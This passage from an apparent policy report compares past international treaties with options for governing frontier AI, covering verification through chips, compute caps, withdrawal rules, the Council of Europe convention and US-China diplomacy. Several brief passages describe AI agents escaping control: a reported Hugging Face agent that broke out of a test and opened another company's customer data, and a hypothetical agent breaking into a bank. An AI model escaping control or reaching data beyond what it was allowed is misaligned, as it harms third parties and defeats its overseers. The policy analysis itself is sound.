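A ship's own country issues its safety certificates, but inspectors in any member country's port can check the ship and stop it from leaving if it is dangerous. A 1978 protocol requires its members to give ships from non-members "no more favourable treatment". A shipowner therefore gains little by registering in a country that ignores the convention, since the ship can still be inspected and held in members' ports.

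### Two weapons treaties

The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention have almost the same goal and nearly the same number of members, but only the Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1997 | 1975 |
| Members | 193 | 189 |
| Declarations | Compulsory, for weapons and many industrial plants | Requested yearly, but not by the treaty itself |
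| Routine inspections | Yes | None |
| If one member suspects another | It can demand a challenge inspection | It can complain to the UN Security Council |

By July 2023, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had verified the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. They also inspect ordinary chemical factories, which must declare their work with listed substances. Members may not trade some of these substances with non-members.

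The Chemical Weapons Convention's list of controlled chemicals can change without ratification. After the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England in March 2018, members added the Novichok group of nerve agents. The change took effect in June 2020, more than two years after the attack.

The convention's strongest tool is the challenge inspection. Any member can demand one at any site in another member's territory, and that member cannot refuse. The inspected state can cover sensitive equipment and negotiate what the inspectors see, but it must make every reasonable effort to show that it is complying. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop a request it considers frivolous or abusive, but only with 31 votes and within 12 hours.

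The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of another member's territory, but no member is known to have done so. Syria joined in 2013, and investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons later concluded that its air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017, but even then nobody used the procedure. A government that demands an inspection may reveal its intelligence sources, and it will strengthen its opponent if the inspectors find nothing. The threat of inspection might still deter some cheating, though nobody can measure how much. An AI treaty should not depend on a similar inspection power unless it gives somebody a routine reason to use it.

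Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have weaker means of checking compliance. The Soviet Union helped write the treaty and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed bad meat until President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes how the United States and Russia still accuse each other of violations. Neither can demand an inspection, and either can veto an investigation in the Security Council.

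Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent more than six years negotiating a protocol that would have required declarations and visits to laboratories. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose defence research and drug companies' secrets. Supporters replied that even imperfect visits would make cheating harder. The American argument had some basis in biology, because a dangerous microbe can be grown from a tiny sample in a laboratory that also makes vaccines, whereas a chemical arsenal takes tonnes of material and a large plant.

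For inspectors, frontier AI resembles chemical weapons during training and biological weapons afterwards. A large training run needs a huge data centre that they could find, but the finished model fits on a few drives and anyone who has it can copy it.

### Peer review

Some agreements have neither inspectors nor penalties. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, negotiated after the Chernobyl disaster and in force since 1996, covers civil nuclear power plants on land. Its members promise to keep an independent regulator and to assess the safety of their plants. Every three years each government writes a report, and the others send questions about it and discuss it at a meeting in Vienna.

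Peer review can spread good practice, as it did in the American nuclear industry's own system, which had the backing of a powerful regulator and an insurer. Reviews under the Convention on Nuclear Safety have no similar backing. Japan had taken part in several rounds before the 2011 accident at Fukushima, where the sea defences were far too low for the tsunami. Switzerland then proposed a binding rule that plants must be designed to prevent long-term contamination of the surrounding area, and that owners of older plants must upgrade them towards this goal. The United States and others opposed it, and in 2015 members adopted a non-binding declaration with similar aims.

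The Financial Stability Board (FSB) has even less formal power but has changed national law more. The G20 governments created it in 2009, after the financial crisis. It has no treaty, and its members are finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 countries and the EU. In 2015 it decided that the world's roughly 30 most important banks should have enough shares and long-term debt to absorb heavy losses without public money. From 2022 the minimum was 18 percent of a bank's assets, weighted by risk. The FSB could not enforce this, but American regulators made their version binding in 2016 and the EU legislated in 2019.

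This worked because the people who agreed on the standard also ran the agencies that would apply it, and existing laws let them write binding rules at home. A bank that wanted to operate in New York or Frankfurt then had to satisfy the local regulator. But without a treaty, governments can delay without legal penalty. Banking regulators agreed on another set of capital rules in 2017, and both the United States and the EU missed the January 2023 deadline. National law can also go unused. When Credit Suisse failed in 2023, the Swiss government arranged a sale to its rival UBS instead of following the planned procedure for a failing bank. Holders of the bank's riskiest bonds lost about 16 billion Swiss francs, but the sale spared holders of senior bonds, which were meant to absorb losses under that procedure.

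A proposed technology stability board for AI would borrow the design of the Financial Stability Board. It would start at a disadvantage because few of its members would have domestic regulators with powers over frontier models.

### The four parts compared

| Agreement | How rules change | Who checks | What outsiders lose | What members gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Consensus or vote, binding on all | A committee, with independent air measurements | Trade in controlled chemicals | Money for poorer countries |
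| Chicago Convention | Council vote; states may opt out openly | ICAO auditors, then foreign regulators | Access to foreign routes, if their supervision is weak | Recognition of licences and certificates |
| SOLAS | Silence counts as acceptance | Inspectors in port | Little, but their ships face the same rules | Certificates that foreign ports accept |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Simplified procedure for the chemical list | OPCW inspectors | Trade in some listed chemicals | Help if attacked |
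| Biological Weapons Convention | Each state must accept an amendment | Nobody | Nothing specific | A promise of scientific cooperation |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | Ratification by three-quarters of members | Other members, by reading reports | Nothing specific | Advice |
| FSB | Consensus, then national law | Peer review | A say in the standards | Influence and credibility with investors |

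The number of members is a poor guide to how well an agreement works. The Biological Weapons Convention has almost as many members as the Chemical Weapons Convention, partly because it requires so little of them. Under the more effective agreements, someone outside the accused government could find out what it was doing and respond with a practical measure less drastic than breaking off relations, such as detaining a ship or refusing a new route.

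Treaties also differ in how easily a government can leave. Finke surveyed the clauses on ending or leaving eight agreements and found that none sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Most let a member withdraw after giving notice. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, a member need only cite extraordinary events and wait three months, though none has done so. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under a similar clause. A treaty therefore makes it harder for the next government to drop a safety practice, but the delay is often only a few months.

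### The nuclear analogy

Many proposals for an international AI agreement draw on the nuclear field more than on any of these. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects for secret weapons work. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, five states kept their nuclear weapons and promised to work towards disarmament, while the other members gave up the right to make them, accepted IAEA inspections and received access to peaceful technology.

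Belfield (2024) adapts this bargain to AI chips in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. An international agency would check that each country regulates its frontier developers properly. Countries that failed the check could not import the most advanced chips. Belfield argues that chips are easier to control than nuclear supplies because many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while each sensitive item on the nuclear exporters' list has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide. The proposal assumes that the best models will keep needing more computing power. Belfield accepts that the proposal would be much less attractive if that changed because of better algorithms or because training was spread across many sites.

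Critics think AI and nuclear technology are too different for the comparison to hold. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from the nuclear field and collected the main objections. AI has uses throughout the economy, while a nuclear weapon has one. Software is harder to detect than uranium and changes much faster. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled early nuclear work. States also disagree about how dangerous AI is. Even the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its rules. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the NPT and tested a bomb three years later.

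Hatz accepts most of these differences but still finds the comparison useful, because failures can be instructive too. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. One work that Hatz reviews concludes that an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead will look just as unfair to its rivals. It also argues that the NPT became possible only after both superpowers could destroy each other and wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

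This is a convincing defence of studying nuclear history, but it doesn't justify copying the IAEA. The analogy holds up best on a narrower point, verification. Mauricio Baker, whose work Hatz also covers, argues that verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable as past nuclear verification if inspectors focused on chips and governments prepared the methods in advance. That would help inspectors find large training runs but do little about copies of a finished model, a problem uranium doesn't pose.

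### How far the conditions for success hold for AI

Concentrated supply is the condition most favourable to international rules for AI. A handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and Belfield expects that international rules for frontier AI could focus on five to ten developers. Inspectors would have far fewer sites to visit than OPCW inspectors do.

The danger from AI is harder to measure than the hazards covered by earlier treaties. Inspectors can weigh a chemical and count lifeboats. They could also count chips and estimate the FLOPs in a training run, so a treaty could limit training compute much as the Montreal Protocol limited tonnes of CFCs. But a tonne of CFC-11 does the same damage whoever makes it, while the danger from a model trained with 10^26 FLOPs depends on the algorithms, the data and the safeguards.

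Countries that stay out of an AI agreement could lose access to advanced chips or to the members' markets. This threat would probably persuade most countries that import their chips. It is weaker against China, because the United States has restricted chip exports there since 2022. Offering to restore China's access if it joins might work better than threatening to cut it off.

The economics are much less favourable for AI than they were for ozone. A country that gave up CFCs could buy a substitute and still have refrigerators, but a country that gave up a more capable model would have no substitute with the same benefits. The American government could also expect to gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country did, whereas a country that restrains its AI developers on its own may fall behind a rival. Governments that came to expect a catastrophe at home would have a reason to hold back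 whatever others did.

These agreements often followed disasters, such as the sinking of the *Titanic* and the Chernobyl accident, but a disaster was neither necessary nor sufficient. The first ozone treaty came before the report of the Antarctic ozone hole, and the NPT came 23 years after Hiroshima. Critics of the nuclear analogy point out that AI has had no disaster comparable to Hiroshima. The AI incidents of 2026 gave governments evidence that models can escape control, but governments do not yet agree on how bad the consequences could be.

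Speed is the condition existing treaties are least able to meet. A Montreal adjustment takes at least a year from proposal to effect, because it requires six months' notice before the meeting and another six months after the decision. A SOLAS amendment normally takes at least two years. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, as in the earlier example, a limit that was right when proposed would be almost three times too high after the Montreal procedure and eight times too high after the SOLAS one. Members could avoid some of this delay by agreeing in advance on a limit that falls automatically, or by letting a technical body set it.

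The Vienna Convention could begin with research and leave limits for later because the ozone layer was thinning slowly. Finke argues that AI is moving faster, so restrictions would have to come first, and members would use the following five years to agree on the conditions for relaxing them. In extraordinary circumstances, any member could leave on four months' notice, a period based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far.

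## Obstacles to a binding international agreement on frontier AI

Governments have negotiated one binding treaty on AI, and it has not yet taken effect. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024. The convention covers AI in general and has no rules specific to frontier models, but it is the best available evidence of what governments will accept.

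### What the convention requires

The Council of Europe's (2024) AI convention requires each party to adopt measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Where appropriate, these include testing a system before its first use. Each party must also give affected people a way to complain, appoint an independent body to oversee compliance, and consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban. Each party must report within two years to a Conference of the Parties, which can make recommendations but cannot impose fines. The convention sets no compute threshold and no deadline for reporting incidents.

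The main duties in the Council of Europe's AI convention apply directly to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other private activity, a party must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the convention's principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". The EU and Norway chose the first option, the EU through its AI Act, and Ukraine chose the second, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch government's treaty database on Overheid.nl.

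The United States and its non-European allies had pressed for this choice, and the EU gave way partly because the Americans might otherwise have left the talks, according to The Loop's *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us*. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemption of most private activity to limit the convention's effect. "Exemption" slightly overstates it, because every party must address private risks, but the text leaves open how much they must do. This is a large gap because private companies build nearly all frontier models.

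The convention does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security. A government could therefore train a frontier model for its armed forces without any duty under the convention. The convention also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exception to the research exclusion may be wider than the one in the AI Act, which is for "testing in real world conditions". An agent that escapes from a test and opens another company's customer data, as happened at Hugging Face, plausibly interferes with privacy rights even if nobody intended to test it in the outside world.

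The Council of Europe's AI convention takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three of the Council's member states. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but counts only towards the five because it is not a member state. By 23 October, Overheid.nl listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but no ratification besides the EU's. If four more signatories, including at least three member states, had ratified on 10 December, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027.

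China took no part in the negotiations. It can join only after the convention is in force, and only if every existing party agrees to invite it.

### Signing without ratifying

The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", according to the Hungarian business site Portfolio. It is hard law in form because a treaty binds the states that ratify it, but so far its effect is mostly expressive. A government that signs can present itself as supporting AI rules based on human rights without having to change its own laws yet.

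Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The state can end this duty by making clear that it does not intend to join, as the United States did in 2002 with the treaty that created the International Criminal Court.

Portfolio gives two explanations for the delay. Ratification can require a parliamentary vote, a legal review and new domestic rules. The Conference of the Parties would also start to interpret the convention once it was in force, so governments may hold back because they don't want their choices narrowed while competitors accept no similar duties. Two years is not unusually slow for a treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention took more than four years to enter into force, though it needed 65 ratifications and this convention needs only five.

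The EU could ratify the convention early because it had already passed the AI Act. Once the convention is in force, the EU will have an international duty that it has promised to fulfil through the act, so a later EU government that wanted to remove the act's main provisions would have to find another way to comply. A treaty can therefore help consolidate an existing domestic law, even if it creates few new duties.

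### Rivalry between states

A treaty that limited frontier AI would require far more of governments. Like the two developers in the earlier example, each country might gain by dropping a safeguard that its rival kept, and the gains could include military power.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) accepts for the sake of argument that countries are in an AI race, but argues that dropping safety rules would not help any of them win. He gives three reasons. First, leads disappear quickly, since the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months. Second, well-designed regulation often helps innovation. Third, a race without safeguards spreads dangerous capabilities to adversaries and may end with systems that nobody controls.

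The first reason depends on what a country can do with a short lead. Finke puts the United States about seven months ahead of China. That lead may matter little if China then catches up, but it could be decisive if US models speed up US research so much that the country pulls away. Both outcomes are possible. The second reason rests largely on studies of environmental rules, whose findings may not apply to AI. The third is the most relevant to a treaty, because it changes what each government stands to gain.

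Suppose two countries each decide whether to limit their most dangerous AI development. Because an uncontrolled model could harm the country that built it, racing ahead alone is worth less than a limit that both keep:

| | B limits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A limits** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A races** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A now does better to limit if B does, and to race if B races. Let p be the chance, in A's view, that B will keep to the limit. Limiting is worth 4p to A on average, and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), so A should limit when

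4p > 2p + 1, which means p > 0.5

A will comply without the threat of a fine if it thinks B is more likely than not to comply, and inspections could give A that confidence. In the companies' example, by contrast, each company did better by dropping the safeguard whatever its rival did, so trust alone could not persuade either to keep it.

It is unclear which of these situations the American and Chinese governments believe they are in. Finke assumes that countries willing to negotiate a limit would take AI about as seriously as governments took nuclear war in the 1960s, and notes that many leading figures in AI from both countries signed a 2023 statement comparing the two risks. Most of these signatories were scientists and executives, not ministers. A government that sees AI mainly as a source of growth would value racing alone at well above 3.

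### Checking compliance

If trust is the main obstacle, verification matters more than penalties. Most verification proposals start with chips, because large training runs need many of them. At the speed assumed earlier, a hidden site with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips would need about 290 days to reach 10^26 FLOPs. It would use roughly 14 megawatts, as much electricity as 11,000 American homes. Intelligence agencies would have most of a year to notice the site, or less if it used faster chips.

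Inspectors would also have to find out what declared chips were doing. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to do this without watching every computation. Each chip would occasionally save a digital fingerprint of the model in its memory, and the developer would keep a record of its training runs. Inspectors would pick chips at random, read their fingerprints, and repeat short stretches of the recorded training to check that the results matched the fingerprints. An undeclared run would leave fingerprints that did not match any record.

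Random checks can be surprisingly powerful. If a country has declared a million chips and secretly uses 2 percent of them for a forbidden run, the chance that 200 randomly chosen chips include at least one of these is

1 − 0.98^200 ≈ 98%

But the sample would miss smuggled chips that the country never declared, so an accurate count of chips, from the factory onwards, has to come first. The method also fails if the government can alter the fingerprints.

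In a 2025 report, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues identified six largely independent ways to verify compliance, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. A government would have to defeat several at once to cheat with little risk of being caught. However, many of the technologies did not yet exist or had not been through serious attempts to break them. Inspections also carry a risk, because the access inspectors need to detect cheating may let them steal a company's methods.

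Software is even harder to check. Researchers can share a better algorithm in a short file, and a finished model can run on far fewer chips than were needed to train it. Training is also difficult to distinguish from ordinary use. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and learns from the successful attempts. During these attempts, its chips do much the same work as chips answering customers.

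A limit can still be useful despite these obstacles. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreement to limit nuclear missiles in 1972. The agreement had no inspectors, so both sides relied on satellites to check compliance. They limited missile launchers because satellites could count silos but not missiles in storage. An AI agreement could likewise begin with what outsiders can see, such as very large data centres, and add more intrusive checks as verification methods improve.

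### What would the agreement limit?

Limits that are easy to measure can miss part of the danger. Finke assumes a cap on the compute used to train a model, which negotiators would have to define carefully. Under a cap of 10^26 FLOPs, a developer might train one model with 9 × 10^25 FLOPs, use another 5 × 10^25 to generate training data with it, and train a second model on that data with 9 × 10^25 more. Neither training run exceeds the cap, but producing the second model takes 2.3 × 10^26 FLOPs in total.

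A treaty could partly address this problem by adopting a rule from a recital (an explanatory passage) in the EU's AI Act, which adds together the computing power used for initial training, generating artificial training data and later fine-tuning. Inspectors would then need to trace which earlier models and data a model was built from, as well as count the chips used to train it.

Better algorithms are harder to address because a cap on compute does not stop them, as Finke acknowledges. If the compute needed for a given capability kept halving every eight months, it would halve 7.5 times in five years. A developer could then do with 10^26 FLOPs what had required about 1.8 × 10^28 when the agreement began. Algorithmic progress would probably be slower under a cap, since researchers discover many improvements through large experiments. Even so, the cap would have to fall over time to hold capabilities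 steady.

Negotiators could instead limit capabilities directly, for example by banning "superintelligence", but they would need tests that every party accepted. A less ambitious agreement would be easier to define. Governments could promise to tell each other when a model escapes its developer's control, or to test models before the largest training runs continue, without agreeing on how capable a model may become.

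### How quickly a member could leave and resume

A limit also needs rules for ending it. Finke distinguishes between relaxing the limit because it has achieved its purpose and a member leaving because it has changed its mind.

An expiry date is a simple way to handle the first case, and nobody can dispute it. But development may still be unsafe when the date arrives, and companies that expect the limit to end could spend the final months preparing to race. A council of experts could judge the danger more accurately, but governments that weighed the risks differently might reject its advice. Finke therefore considers giving the experts narrower questions, such as whether researchers can prove that a system will meet stated safety requirements. Such a condition is easier to check, but a system could meet it and still be dangerous in a way the requirements don't cover.

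Finke recommends a notice period of four months for early withdrawal, in case a country outside the agreement has bought enough chips to catch up and begins to build a data centre. Members would have time to leave before the data centre was ready, particularly if it was a full gigawatt site, for which the quickest planned construction takes 12 months. About 28 percent of the 86 agreements in an earlier study had notice periods of four months or less.

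The calculation works less well for a member that leaves, because it may already have the data centres and be using them to run existing models. During the notice period it could prepare the data and software for a new training run, then start the run the day after the limit stopped applying. With a million H100 chips at the speed assumed above, it would reach 10^27 FLOPs in 29 days. So five months after giving notice, it could have a model trained with ten times the permitted compute. The notice would let the other members start at the same time, but not prevent a new race.

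Leaving out a withdrawal clause would not solve this. International law generally forbids withdrawal from a treaty without such a clause unless the parties meant to allow it. There is a narrow exception for a fundamental change of circumstances, and Finke suggests that an outsider's sudden chance to overtake the members might qualify. A determined government can also leave unlawfully. For example, the United Nations still does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

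Some researchers propose physically slowing a country's exit from an agreement. Members would jointly hold digital keys to each other's AI data centres, so any member could halt another's development by withholding its key. Finke hopes for this kind of system but does not assume it will exist. Governments would also find it politically hard to accept, since the same chips may run their hospitals and banks, and a rival could threaten to switch those chips off.

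An easy exit does make governments more willing to join, which is why Finke ranks preserving sovereignty above ease of verification. Without shared keys, the main consequence for a country that broke the agreement would be damage to its reputation, so a clause that lets a worried government leave openly may be better than one that encourages it to cheat.

### Two thirds of the US Senate

Even a well-designed treaty might fail in Washington. The US Constitution lets the president ratify a treaty only if two thirds of the senators present consent, which means 67 votes if all 100 take part. As with overriding a veto, Democrats would need up to 11 Republicans, and the president would first have to submit the treaty. Past votes show that this is difficult but possible:

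| Treaty | Year | For and against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 1988 | 83–0 | Approved |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1997 | 74–26 | Approved |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 1999 | 48–51 | Rejected |
| Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities | 2012 | 61–38 | Rejected, five votes short |
| Kigali Amendment | 2022 | 69–27 | Approved |

The Senate's vote on the Kigali Amendment is the most encouraging precedent for an AI treaty. American chemical companies, which wanted to sell substitutes for HFCs, supported the amendment, and 21 Republicans voted for it. Frontier developers might similarly support a treaty that bound their foreign competitors.

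A president can also join some agreements without the Senate's approval. In 2013 the United States joined the Minamata Convention on mercury by executive action, because existing American law already allowed the government to meet its duties. The same route would be much easier for AI if Congress had first passed something like the FRONTIER Act. Congress could also approve an agreement by ordinary legislation, as it does for most trade deals. In practice, ordinary legislation usually needs 60 votes in the Senate.

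Agreements that are easy to join are often easy to leave. President Obama joined the 2015 Paris climate agreement without a Senate vote, and the United States has since left, rejoined and left again. Senate approval does not always prevent withdrawal. The Senate had approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but President George W. Bush withdrew from it without asking the Senate. In December 2023 Congress barred presidents from leaving NATO without the consent of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. A law implementing an AI treaty could include the same restriction, although no court has tested the NATO one.

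### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China, the two countries whose participation matters most, have agreed to talk. On 25 September 2026, after President Trump met President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. The different names suggest that agreeing on a legal definition would be hard. The Shenzhen meeting followed on 19 November, but by early December these contacts had produced no binding agreement between the two countries.

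An incident channel between the US and China could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an AI agent escaped from an American company and broke into a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government unless Washington promptly explained what had happened. But the channel works only if both sides use it. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

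The Paris Call for AI safety and security, of 9 November, contains more detailed promises but has fewer powerful signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI, along with four civil society organisations. The United States, China, Google, Meta and xAI are not listed. The call remains open to others.

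The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They will publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and add them to a shared public collection. They also commit to independent outside evaluation and to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. The promise of compliance adds little in countries without such standards. The third commitment is to share information and early warnings, according to Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026).

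The French presidency's announcement contains no timetable or penalties (Libnanews, *International security of the AI*, 2026). Britain and Japan took part in the discussion but were not listed among the signatories, and Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models. The United States and Britain had also declined to sign a broader declaration at the Paris AI summit of February 2025, where Vice President JD Vance warned against "excessive regulation", according to DW (2025).

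Canada has proposed a technology stability board modeled on the Financial Stability Board, which Prime Minister Mark Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. Like that board, it would depend on governments to turn its standards into law. The EU has also renewed its push for international rules.

The G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China. Its leaders are due to meet in Florida in mid-December 2026. Britain takes over the presidency in 2027, and Libnanews reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants AI at the top of the agenda to advance international standards.

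| Initiative | Stage in early December 2026 | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | One of five necessary ratifications by late October | Only once in force, and only on parties |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Announced in September | No |
| Paris Call | Open for further signatures | No |
| Technology stability board | Proposal | No, if it follows the financial model |
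| British G20 plans | For 2027 | No; G20 declarations are political |

Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, argue that the AI industry's own warnings make international legal work urgent. None of the many efforts listed above would yet make it unlawful for a state to let a company train a model that the company could not control.

### Domestic laws that reach foreign developers

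Until a treaty exists, the laws of one jurisdiction can have some of the same effects. The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that puts a model on the EU market, including one based in California or Shenzhen. If the developer uses the same safety procedures for every version of its model, people outside the EU benefit too.

Control over market access gives the EU influence only over companies that have something to lose in Europe. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. But DeepSeek had published its model's weights, so anyone in Italy could still download and run the model. The EU also has little influence through market access over a foreign model that its developer uses only internally, or one built for a foreign army.

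Laws that apply to foreign companies may also provoke resistance. A government that sees another country's rules as a burden on its companies can threaten trade penalties, and a developer can release its best models elsewhere first. A domestic law's reach abroad depends on how much the foreign company and its government value the market of the country that passed it.

### Recognising each other's checks

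Governments could reduce the burden of inspections by accepting each other's. Under an agreement between the United States and the EU that became fully operational for human medicines in 2019, each side's regulators can rely on the other's inspections of medicine factories instead of repeating them. Each side first spent years assessing whether the other's inspectors were good enough.

Rules for frontier AI differ too much for jurisdictions to rely fully on each other's audits. An audit in Illinois will check whether a developer followed its own framework, while the EU's AI Act also requires the developer to mitigate systemic risk. The EU could accept the Illinois audit as evidence that a developer ran a particular test, but it would still have to judge whether the safeguards were adequate.

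Common testing methods would make that judgement easier. The Prime Minister of Canada's text gives a role to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies that test AI. Small differences in method can matter a great deal. If a model has a 20 percent chance of completing a cyberattack on each independent attempt, a laboratory that allows one attempt will record a 20 percent success rate. A laboratory that allows ten attempts and counts any success will record

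1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%

If the legal threshold were 50 percent, the first laboratory would pass the model and the second would fail it. A shared standard could set the number of attempts and the tools available to the model, but it would not oblige any government to act on the result. A poor standard could also lead all governments to miss the same danger.

### Conditions on chip sales

Exporting countries can put conditions on the sale of advanced chips, such as limits on who uses them and where. In 2025, members of Congress proposed requiring a way to check where exported chips are. One method is for a trusted server to send the chip a coded message and time the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler cannot make the reply travel faster,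 but someone who extracted the chip's secret key could answer from another machine.

Checking the location of AI chips would make it harder to build a hidden data centre, though it would not reveal what the chips were computing. It could also help prepare for a treaty, because inspectors would start with a reliable count of at least the newer chips.

Conditions on chip exports have two weaknesses as a substitute for a treaty. They bind the buyers but not the United States, so China is likely to see them as a way to preserve an American lead and to invest more in its own chips. They are also easy to reverse. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China, in return for the US government receiving 25 percent of the sales. The previous rules had barred those exports because the chips were too powerful. Changing the policy did not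 require the consent of a treaty partner or a vote in Congress.
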